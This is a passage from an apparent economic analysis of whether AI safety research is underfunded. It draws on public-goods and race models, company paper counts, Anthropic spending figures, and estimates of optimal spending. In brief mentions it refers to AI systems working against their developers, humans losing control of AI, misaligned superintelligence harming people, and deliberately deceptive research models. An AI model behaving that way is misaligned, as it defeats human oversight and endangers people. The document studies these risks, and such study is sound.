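Suppose that in the five-developer example, every dollar a developer spends on shared research also brings it a private benefit of 50 cents. Each developer then pays as long as 100/G is greater than 0.5, so the total reaches 200. If the private benefit is 80 cents, the total reaches 500.

Whether this closes the gap depends on where the 80 cents come from. If a developer's research helps it hire people who would otherwise have joined its rivals, the rivals lose what it gains. The joint optimum stays at 500, and the developers reach it. If the 80 cents come from a better product and nobody loses, the research is also worth more to the group, so the joint optimum rises to 2,500. The developers still fund only 500, a fifth of that. Strong commercial incentives can therefore produce a lot of research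 and still leave a large shortfall.

The private benefit of preventing rare catastrophes is much smaller. Trout argues that protection against an unlikely and uncertain event gives a company no reliable advantage over its competitors, especially if it is a start-up that has to show investors fast growth. His evidence that developers neglected these risks is mainly press reports that companies had rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or released models before finishing the tests. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" priority when the survey's examples of safety research included more everyday problems, such as biased decisions. That suggests the experts worried most about neglect of catastrophic risks, but the survey measured their opinions, not what developers spent on safety.

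### What companies have published

If commercial incentives matter this much, they should affect which topics companies work on. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper counted as a company's if it appeared on the company's website or its first author worked there. They sorted the papers by topic and considered how work on each topic would help a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products.

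| Topic | Papers | What a company gains, according to Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback | 31 | Much more helpful chatbots and fewer embarrassing answers |
| Interpretability | 19 | Easier hiring, and perhaps better models in the long run |
| Robustness | 10 | Access to high-stakes markets, such as surgery |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and customers |
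| Power-seeking | 3 | Little, and restraints might make products less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | More dependable products, though some of the work is very theoretical |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little in the near term |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Help with privacy law and safety cases |
| Models deliberately built to misbehave | 1 | Little, and possible legal trouble |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | AI agents that work together better, though it is hard to say who is to blame for failures |

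They also found no papers on controlling AI systems that may be working against their developers.

The largest topic, human feedback, has the clearest commercial return. Researchers first developed training with human feedback as a safety technique, and it turned out to make chatbots much more useful. Interpretability research is harder to explain by its commercial return. Delaney and colleagues expected most customers to take little notice of it and thought regulation could make companies more or less willing to work on it. Rules that require explainable decisions would reward a company that understood its models well, but progress in interpretability might also bring such rules sooner.

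They suggest that the amount of interpretability research may owe more to Anthropic's values and history than to incentives that all companies face. They credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, although their own total for the topic is 19. On either total, Anthropic wrote more than 60% of the papers. It looks like the developer in the example that gains twice as much as the others and pays for everyone, so the supply of this research depended heavily on one company's decisions.

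Delaney and colleagues named three topics that would probably progress slowly without outside funding: models deliberately built to misbehave, interacting AI systems, and safety by design, which means building AI to be safer from the start. A company that builds a deceptive model for research might create evidence that helps a plaintiff show it knew its products were dangerous. Incentives can also lower the quality of research, because a company that gains from passing safety evaluations has a reason to design easy ones.

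These paper counts are a weak guide to how much a company spent or how good the work was. The search also missed some relevant work, including DeepMind studies of how AI systems cooperate, and it stopped in July 2024. Delaney and colleagues found a single paper on models deliberately built to misbehave, but OpenAI's later research on emergent misalignment would fit that topic. Companies have therefore done at least some work on a topic that seemed commercially unattractive in 2024.

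### How far companies can keep results private

Companies don't have to publish their safety research. Delaney and colleagues note that a company may withhold a result because it could also help rivals build more capable models, because it could help attackers, or because the researchers don't want to spend time writing a paper. They thought companies were more likely to withhold work on robustness than work on interpretability, which is less useful to attackers.

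A company can also delay publishing. If a method remains useful for two years before something better replaces it, a six-month delay gives its inventor sole use of it for a quarter of that time. The company risks someone else publishing first, which was a real possibility with sparse autoencoders in 2023.

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can also hide how it monitors the model. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, call AI knowledge "leaky" because others rapidly copy, reverse-engineer or distil it. But distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers, can capture only what shows up in those answers. A user of Claude or Gemini can see that the model refused a request, but not which probe flagged it or how the developer trained that probe. Unpublished monitoring methods are therefore probably easier to keep secret than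 a new capability, although the people who built them can take that knowledge to a new employer.

Patents give weaker protection to safety methods that companies use internally than to tools they sell openly. An inventor has to describe the invention publicly in return for a temporary right to stop others from using it. But a rival would use a patented interpretability method on its own closed model, where the patent holder couldn't see the infringement.

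Companies can also earn a return on interpretability by selling it as a product. Goodfire, which McGrath co-founded, can charge for software and skilled staff time, which customers can't get by reading a paper. Such a firm has a reason to fund research that improves its tools, and to withhold some of the details. It has much less reason to fund general discoveries about how language models work, because other firms could use those discoveries without buying anything. Its market is also limited to models whose internal activity the customer can record.

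Research that a company keeps in-house, licenses or shares in confidence is a club good for as long as the secret or the licence holds. The five-developer example shows what difference this makes, with all amounts in millions of dollars:

| Arrangement | Total spending | Research each developer can use | Net gain per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer keeps its results secret | 500 | 100 | 360.5 |
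| All publish, and each decides alone what to spend | 100 | 100 | 440.5 |
| A club of five shares costs and results | 500 | 500 | 521.5 |
| The five pay for the amount that is best for everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 490.8 |

If developers keep their results secret, none can free-ride on the others, so each spends 100 million dollars on its own research. Total spending is five times as high as with open publication, but no developer knows any more, and each is 80 million dollars worse off. High company spending is therefore poor evidence that the industry has enough research, unless the companies also share their results.

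The club spends the amount that is best for its members, so it has no reason to go beyond 500 million dollars. Doubling its spending would cost each member another 100 million and bring that member only about 69 million in benefits, while the public would gain about 347 million. The club also leaves out anyone who doesn't pay, which matters for catastrophic risk because the developer outside the club may be the least careful one.

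### What competition adds

So far, a developer in the example loses nothing when its rivals do well. In a race for a large prize, it does. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, showed with a simple model how this can reduce safety even when every team would suffer from a disaster. The model works as follows:

1. There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own.
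2. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
3. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.
4. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

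A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε.

- **The gain.** Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning safely is worth e more than watching a rival win safely, and the winner's AI is safe with probability s. The expected gain is ε × s × e/µ.
- **The cost.** The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

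Teams go on cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = µ/(en). If that is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is:

1 − µ/(en)

With µ = 1, this gives:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

These percentages follow from the chosen numbers and are not forecasts. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, so each bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. Information about the teams' capabilities also increases the danger. With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 60% when nobody knows any team's capability, but about 67% when each team knows its own capability or everyone's. This result concerns information about who is ahead, so it isn't an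 argument against publishing safety methods.

Suppose that such a method halves the speed each team in the model loses by being careful, so that a team's score is c − s/2. The same reasoning then gives s = 2µ/(en), and with five teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. Shared research can therefore reduce risk even if the race continues. But a team that alone had the method could be as safe as its rivals and still be faster, so racing teams also have a reason not to share it.

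Teams in this model cannot buy more safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance is p = B × X_p^β, where X_p is the computing power spent on it. Safety, measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, is:

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_s is the computing power spent on safety, and θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2. A developer that doubles its spending on both safety and performance multiplies its safety by 2^(0.5 − 2 × 0.5), or about 0.71, so it ends up less safe than before. Whether real systems behave like this depends on θ, which nobody has measured well. But the calculation shows why growing safety budgets don't prove that developers fund enough safety research.

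Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that a chip running safety experiments can't serve customers or train a stronger model at the same time. When a developer has too few chips to meet demand, doing safety research therefore means giving up revenue or progress.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms choose between speed and safety when developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, which brings AGI sooner and raises the risk of catastrophe if it arrives. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but whether it raises or lowers that risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources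 may go partly into safety and reduce the risk, as UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains.

In the earlier paper *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), the worst outcome of a race was that companies would cut safety until winning was barely worthwhile. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a certain number of firms, the outcome can be worse, because firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

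Suppose that building AGI first is worth 50 to a firm if no catastrophe follows, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and the risk of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. The expected value of winning is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, and the expected value of losing to a rival is −40. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody will, each would rather be first. This may explain why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it.

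One firm can give its rivals less reason to hurry by credibly committing to a slower and safer approach, but credibility is hard to establish. Gan notes that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. Trout cites the company's later decision to disband the team responsible as a sign of neglect. Competitors who see promises like this change have little reason to slow down when a firm makes another.

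Economists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Polborn (2025), who later co-wrote the AGI model, analysed a dangerous race in which additional players made everyone less reckless. In that model, the danger arose once there were at least two competitors, and the most reckless player determined which levels of activity were possible in equilibrium. So the effect of another developer depends on the model's assumptions, and the case for merging developers is weaker than the first two models suggest.

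Competition can also make firms release AI too late. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may delay its release to learn from its rivals' experience, free-riding on their experiments rather than their papers. They also find that firms are more likely to race to release too early when their technologies are more alike.

More safety research may not stop firms from racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms developing AI, where the danger depends on how far capabilities exceed a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research. If the hazard is low enough, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race at full speed, even when the safety threshold rises almost as fast as they can develop AI.

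Some behavioural evidence supports these theories. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simple race. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players responded to their opponent's previous move. A company has lawyers, investors and staff who might restrain it, so the experiment is better evidence about the motive than about what developers would do.

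### Evidence from research in other industries

The models predict a shortfall but not its size. To estimate the size, economists have measured how much one firm's research benefits others. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) follows a large number of US firms over time. Because a company can learn from a rival's research but also lose customers to the rival's better product, the paper estimates the two effects separately.

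When firms do well while others around them spend a lot on research, a promising new technology may be causing both. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter research spending for reasons unrelated to the technology's promise. They found that firms gained more by learning from others' research than they lost in customers to rivals, and that the gross return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid. Using data up to 2015, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) estimated in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from three to four.

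In the five-developer example, the corresponding ratio is five when only the developers benefit and ten when the public does too. If the estimate of four applied to safety research, and its value followed a logarithm as in the example, the best level of spending would be four times what companies would choose. There are several reasons not to rely on that figure:

- **It is an average over all kinds of research.** Work on hallucinations probably resembles ordinary product research. Work on rare catastrophes brings much less private return, so its ratio could be far higher.
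- **It comes from the performance of firms.** A disaster that never happens doesn't appear in any company's accounts, so the estimates leave out the main benefit of some safety research.
- **Some safety research is narrow.** Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms' research brought lower social returns because those firms worked in technological niches. A detailed study of one closed model may help other developers just as little.
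- **Some spillovers may be harmful.** If safety research also speeds up dangerous capabilities, the benefit to other firms could be a cost to society.

The likely funding shortfall also varies by type of safety research. Trout contrasts small improvements to established methods, such as training with human feedback, with exploratory work that may need real scientific breakthroughs. Companies have refined human feedback extensively because it makes their products better. Trout expects them to underfund exploratory research most, because it costs a lot before it yields anything and competitors can use the results once it succeeds. Some interpretability research belongs in that group, especially the attempt to explain how models work in general. But developers have good reason to fund probes that make a commercial service cheaper to monitor.

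## How much is spent, and how much would be enough?

The world probably spends more than a billion dollars a year on AI safety research, but there is no agreed total. Economists who have estimated how much would be enough have arrived at figures hundreds of times larger. Those figures depend on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured.

### What the totals count

An often-repeated estimate puts worldwide spending on AI safety at just over $100 million in 2024. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) gives this figure without a breakdown ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). Another estimate, also without a breakdown, puts spending in the United States alone at $1–2 billion a year.

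Estimates of spending on AI safety research can differ widely because the main funders keep different kinds of accounts. A foundation can list its grants, but a government institute's budget usually covers testing and policy advice as well as research. A company's safety spending is mostly salaries and computing time, and the company has to decide which experiments count as safety research. A total that includes training with human feedback, for example, will be far larger than one that leaves it out.

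Anthropic's recent disclosures allow a rough estimate for one company. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic called this figure conservative because it classed work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers regularly publish how they divide their computing power.

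The company's filing for a stock market listing supplies the dollar amounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, the cost was about $356 million in six months:

| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Amount | Safety computing as a share of it |
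|---|---|---|
| Safety computing (rough estimate) | $0.36 billion | – |
| Computing for training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | 6% |
| All computing | $8.95 billion | 4% |
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | 2.2% |

The estimate extrapolates from one week in July to the previous six months, and some of the $5.93 billion went to internal uses other than research. It also leaves out salaries. Even so, one company seems to have spent over three times as much on safety computing in half a year as the old figure for the whole world in 2024, so that figure is now out of date.

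Anthropic's revenue has kept growing, reaching $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI's was about $6.7 billion in the second quarter, Tech Brew reported. Anthropic gets most of its computing power through long contracts, so its commitments are the nearest equivalent to capital spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. At the early 2026 rate, safety computing would cost about $0.7 billion a year.

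A research budget doesn't include everything a company gives up for safety. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The company took in an average of $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026, so a delay that held back a month's sales could cost more than a year of safety computing.

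In a 2024 article cited by Gan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of $5.93 billion is about $2 billion, more than five times the estimate for Anthropic. But a fixed share doesn't depend on how large the risk is or on what the money would achieve.

### What a risk of catastrophe is worth avoiding

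In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. They put it at about $10 million, so a measure that costs 100,000 people $100 each and saves one life among them just breaks even.

At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's income in the US, where GDP per person is about $85,000. If the danger arrives in ten to twenty years, people could spread the payment over that time, at 5–10% of their income each year. But they would pay this much to remove the risk completely, and research might remove only part of it.

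Jones's rough estimate therefore multiplies three numbers to get the ratio of safety spending to consumption:

effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%

- **Effectiveness** is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests at least 0.01, so doubling the budget would lower a 1% risk to about 0.993%.
- **Risk** is the chance of human extinction from AI, which Jones sets at 1% over the next two decades.
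- **Value of life** is $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000 per person, or about 180.

The full model replaces the first number with a curve. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the risk. Spending a year's GDP on safety would remove half of that removable part, and a second year's GDP would remove half of the removable part that was left. People care only about themselves, and they spend the same share of income on safety each year until the danger arrives after ten years. By then, a typical 40-year-old has about 30 years left to lose, which Jones values at around 120 years of consumption after discounting.

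In this baseline, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year. Over ten years that adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which eliminates 1 − 0.5^1.58, or 67%, of the removable risk. The total risk falls from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones then varied the inputs. With half the risk or half the value of life, the best share was 8.3%. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, it was 5.9%. In 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, the average was 8.1%, although the best share was zero in a third of them. For comparison, the United States lost almost 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

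### Which assumption carries the result

These shares are hard to reconcile with Jones's other numbers. He values eliminating all of the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. But in the baseline, people pay 158% of a year's GDP to eliminate two-thirds of it, which no selfish person should do.

The March 2025 version seems to mix two units. It measures the value of life in years of consumption, but treats the income of a whole ten-year period as if it were one year's. Spending then looks ten times cheaper than it is. In the following table, "low effectiveness" means that spending can remove only a fifth of the risk and that a year's GDP removes only a fifth of that part:

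| Inputs | Best share of GDP, Jones's equation | Best share, counting all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0% |
| Baseline risk, low effectiveness | 0% | 0% |
| Risk of 5% instead of 1% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 5%, low effectiveness | 22.3% | 0% |

Only the 15.8% is Jones's own figure; the others come from solving the equation with different inputs. With all ten years of cost counted and the other inputs at their baseline values, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. In a survey Jones cites, AI researchers' median answer was higher, at 5% or 10% depending on how the question was worded. At a 5% risk, the best share is still 8.3% of GDP, but it drops to zero if effectiveness is low.

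The case for spending several percent of GDP depends mainly on how effectively the money would reduce the risk. The value of a statistical life is fairly well established, and Jones uses values from $5 million to $15 million. Estimates of the risk vary far more, but there are at least surveys of them. There is no comparable evidence on effectiveness, so Jones considers a wide range.

Even the zeros don't mean that a modest budget would be wasted. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a $10 billion research programme breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 3 in a million. On Jones's baseline curve, it would lower the chance by only about 1.2 in a million, because the first $10 billion is hardly more effective than the next. In a real field, the first money can go to the most promising projects. If those are three times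 as effective as the curve assumes, the programme is worth its cost. The curve covers budgets from nothing to the entire economy, and it is least useful for the amounts governments might consider.

### Caring about other people

Jones's baseline gives no weight to anyone who isn't alive yet. When he added one future generation, as large as the present one, and valued each of its lives at twice that of a 40-year-old, the best share rose from 15.8% to 29.5%. If we count all ten years of cost, the same change raises the best share from zero to 4.9%, so a little concern for future people can justify spending that self-interest alone does not.

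Another extension of the model uses foreign aid to estimate how much people will give up to save strangers. Rich countries spend little on foreign aid, so the model gives each stranger's life a small weight. But preventing extinction would save about 8 billion people, and counting them all raises the rough estimate from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%. Altruism increases the benefit of success but not its likelihood, so this result also depends on how effective safety spending is.

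### Objections to the estimates

Impatient_Longtermist concluded from Jones's paper that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much as the world did in 2024. One reader objected that charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates aid programmes, save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of $10 million. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who routinely weigh American lives against American consumption. That answers the objection for a government deciding whether to give up consumption for safety, but a donor with a fixed sum still has to compare how many lives each use of it would save.

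A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked what Jones had assumed about the risk reduction per dollar. The commenter said that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse, and was very concerned about what a sudden $100 billion a year would do. Jones's model allows for spending that has no effect, but not for spending that increases the risk.

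Jones also assumes that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with ours, would harm people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises this assumption and examines what incentives such a system would have to help or harm humans. If some misaligned systems would leave people alone, extinction is less likely than misalignment, and Jones's estimate can account for this by using a lower risk.

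In a second economic estimate, *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction, even at the very low risk suggested by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But they assume that the payments would make a good outcome certain, so their estimate is the most that society should pay for complete protection, which no research programme offers.

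Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. His calculation supports spending much more than $100 million if safety research works reasonably well, but it doesn't establish whether the right amount is $10 billion or $1 trillion.

### Taking computing power from customers or from research

In a November 2026 paper, Gan asked where a developer should get the computing power for more safety research. The developer in Gan's model uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for capability research, which makes its AI models more powerful, and 5% for safety research. The extra computing power for safety can come from either of the other two uses.

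The model covers 18 months of very fast progress, from AI that can do a programmer's job to AI that outperforms the best human experts. In the model, if nothing changes, there is a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI during that time. Gan took these numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the danger at every later moment by e^(−S). If S is 0.7, for example, the danger is half what it would otherwise be. The speed at which S grows depends on the share s of computing power that goes to safety:

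speed = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

At the starting share, with 5% of computing power dedicated to safety, half of the developer's learning comes from the models it has in use. The other half comes from the dedicated computing power, which has diminishing returns. Tripling the share to 15% therefore makes knowledge grow only 37% faster.

The two sources of computing power have different side effects:

- **Customers.** They get less service now, but progress continues on schedule.
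- **Capability research.** Progress slows, so safety knowledge has more time to grow before each more dangerous model arrives. But the world also spends longer exposed to the danger at each stage, and customers wait longer for better models.

When the 18 months are over, the developer no longer needs chips for capability research and can give them to customers. Slowing research also delays that handover, and the resulting loss grows with the number of chips customers could use.

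Gan calculates that if customers could use more than 63.5% of the computing power after development ends, taking extra safety computing from them loses less value than taking it from capability research. If they could use less, capability research should contribute too. This threshold assumes that customers give up 11.5% of the value of their service during the 18 months. It rises with larger sacrifices, because each further cut hurts customers more. Above a sacrifice of about 30%, taking the computing from capability research loses less value, whatever share customers could use later.

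With the 11.5% sacrifice, the customers' share of computing power falls from 45% to 35.2%, and safety's rises from 5% to 14.8%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. If the developer instead does most of the safety research early, the chance falls to 51%. The best such plan starts with more than a third of computing power in safety and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Knowledge gained early protects against all the danger still to come, and customers lose less from early cuts because the models are weaker and the developer has fewer chips.

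The fall from 75% to 51% follows from assumed inputs. Gan didn't estimate the 75%, and if the starting risk is 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. Gan also assumed how productive safety research is, choosing a value so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, another judgement adapted from the AI Futures Project. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when development does. In a variant where the danger continues at full strength and then fades as safety knowledge grows, a fixed 14.5% share for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99.98% to 99.25%. So we can't learn from Gan's model, or from Jones's, whether safety research works well enough to justify the cost.

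It is more useful for deciding whether capability research or customers should give up computing power. If capability research uses more than 63.5% of a developer's computing power, slowing that research is a smaller sacrifice than serving customers less, however much computing power customers could use. This threshold is the same whether the starting risk is 75% or 25%, though other inputs do change the answer. At least 73% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which suggests that research should give up the computing power. But that 73% includes free users and internal work, so the true research share could be below the threshold.

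The US think tank IFP has proposed a conditional version of such a shift. If automated AI research crossed a set risk threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from that research to serving more users or making the automation safer. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, doesn't reserve any computing power for safety research.

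### Can more money buy more research?

More funding produces more research only as fast as researchers, chips and access to models become available. Suppose funding for interpretability doubles in a year, but the number of people able to do the work grows by only 20%. If all the money goes to hiring them, spending per researcher rises by 67%, while the amount of research rises by about a fifth. Higher pay will attract more people eventually, but training them takes time. A budget that grows steadily over several years should therefore buy more research than the same sum spent all at once.

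Chips are scarce too. Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it can't quickly add chips for safety research.

The price of chips also understates what a developer gives up by using them for safety. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion from customers and spent $2.38 billion on the computing that served them, which is about $6.80 of revenue per dollar of computing. If extra computing would have earned revenue at the same rate, moving $1 million of computing from customers to safety research would have cost the company about $6.8 million in sales. A university that rents ordinary chips doesn't lose these sales, but it still needs the developer's permission to study a closed model.

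The shortage of researchers may ease if AI systems can do part of the work. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude carried out an open-ended safety research project, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. It went as follows:

1. Nine copies of Claude received the same research problem, on which there was a known gap in performance to close.
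2. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum, then used what they had learned to try again.
3. After a combined 800 hours, they had closed 97% of the gap. Two human researchers working for a week had closed 23%.

The computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 for each hour that one copy worked. At that price, $1 million would buy more than 44,000 hours, with no need to recruit anyone. For this kind of work, the limit on research would be computing power instead of people.

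This is a single task with a numerical score, so the agents could see whether an idea had worked. They also worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in an ordinary week. Much of interpretability has no such score, so an agent could write a convincing description of a feature and be wrong, as Anthropic's researchers were about the feature that seemed to mean "the sum ends in 5". Agents would then produce results faster than people could check them.

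AI systems seem better suited to repeating known work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. The success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to about as high as the test can measure 15 months later. Applying a published interpretability method to each new model is similar work, but deciding which internal computations are dangerous is much harder to automate.

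Anthropic has AI systems doing a good deal of its research. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. In the July sample, 12% of the computing power for research done by AI went to safety, compared with 6% for all AI research, according to Soni. So the research Anthropic has handed to AI isn't tilted away from safety, at least by the company's own labels.

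*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of AI research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than people. If that share rises quickly in safety research, a fund that pays only salaries won't cover a growing part of what the field needs. The paper also notes that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research.

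How much is enough depends partly on how fast AI advances. An independent monitoring group found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). At twice the speed, a constant yearly budget pays for only half as much safety research before each new level of capability, unless automation makes that research cheaper at the same rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which computing power becomes the only limit on AI progress. Anthropic says that whether researchers could solve alignment in that case is "something we are least certain about".

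## Could paying for it speed up dangerous capabilities?

A published result about how models work can help a developer build a stronger model as well as a safer one, and stronger models can do more harm. If safety research also advances capabilities, subsidizing it could raise the risk of catastrophe. Blomquist and colleagues described some safety research as entangled with capability for this reason. Interpretability has produced a few such spillovers, and companies now sell it partly as a way to build better models. The known cases are too small to show that the field does more harm than good, but they affect which projects deserve public money.

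### When research raises the risk

Suppose that a piece of research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fraction s at any given level of capability. The same research also makes models more capable, which raises the risk by a fraction k. Together, the two effects multiply the risk by:

(1 − s)(1 + k)

Suppose safety research reduces risk by a fraction s, but also speeds up dangerous capabilities, which increases risk by a fraction k. Total risk is then multiplied by (1 − s)(1 + k). The research does harm if this product is greater than 1, which happens when k > s/(1 − s). If s is 10%, the break-even value of k is about 11%. If k is only 5%, the risk falls by 5.5%.

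That calculation assumes that every developer uses the safety method. All developers want stronger models, but a careless one may ignore the safety method and use only the part of the research that improves capability. If the developers who adopt the method account for just 30% of the risk, the method lowers total risk by 3% instead of 10%. The same research then raises total risk by about 2% (0.97 × 1.05 ≈ 1.02).

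Both s and k should include only what the subsidy changes. If capability researchers would have found the same improvement six months later anyway, k is the harm from having it six months sooner.

This reasoning is part of a wider idea called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A funder following it can support research with some capability spillover if the safety gain is large enough. Nobody has measured s or k for a real research programme, so the evidence consists of individual cases and correlations between test scores.

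### Training from human feedback

The best-known case is training from human feedback, which developers use to make chatbots polite, harmless and helpful. It works as follows:

1. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. A reward model, which is a language model altered to produce a single score, learns to predict their choices.
3. The main model learns to write answers that get high scores.

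*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes the standard way to train a reward model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 73%.

People may prefer an answer because it is less harmful or because it solves their problem better. The reward model combines both reasons into one number, so the main model learns to be safer and more useful. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument against counting this work as safety research: people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to satisfy people also trains it to be smarter. The largest effect on capability may have been indirect, since more useful chatbots bring in revenue that pays for stronger models.

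It's hard to say whether the technique raised or lowered the overall risk, because we don't know how developers would have made their models behave without it, or how much more slowly the industry would have grown.

### Induction heads and new architectures

The most discussed case from interpretability is induction heads, components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued that these components account for most of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. Other researchers soon used the idea to design new kinds of model.

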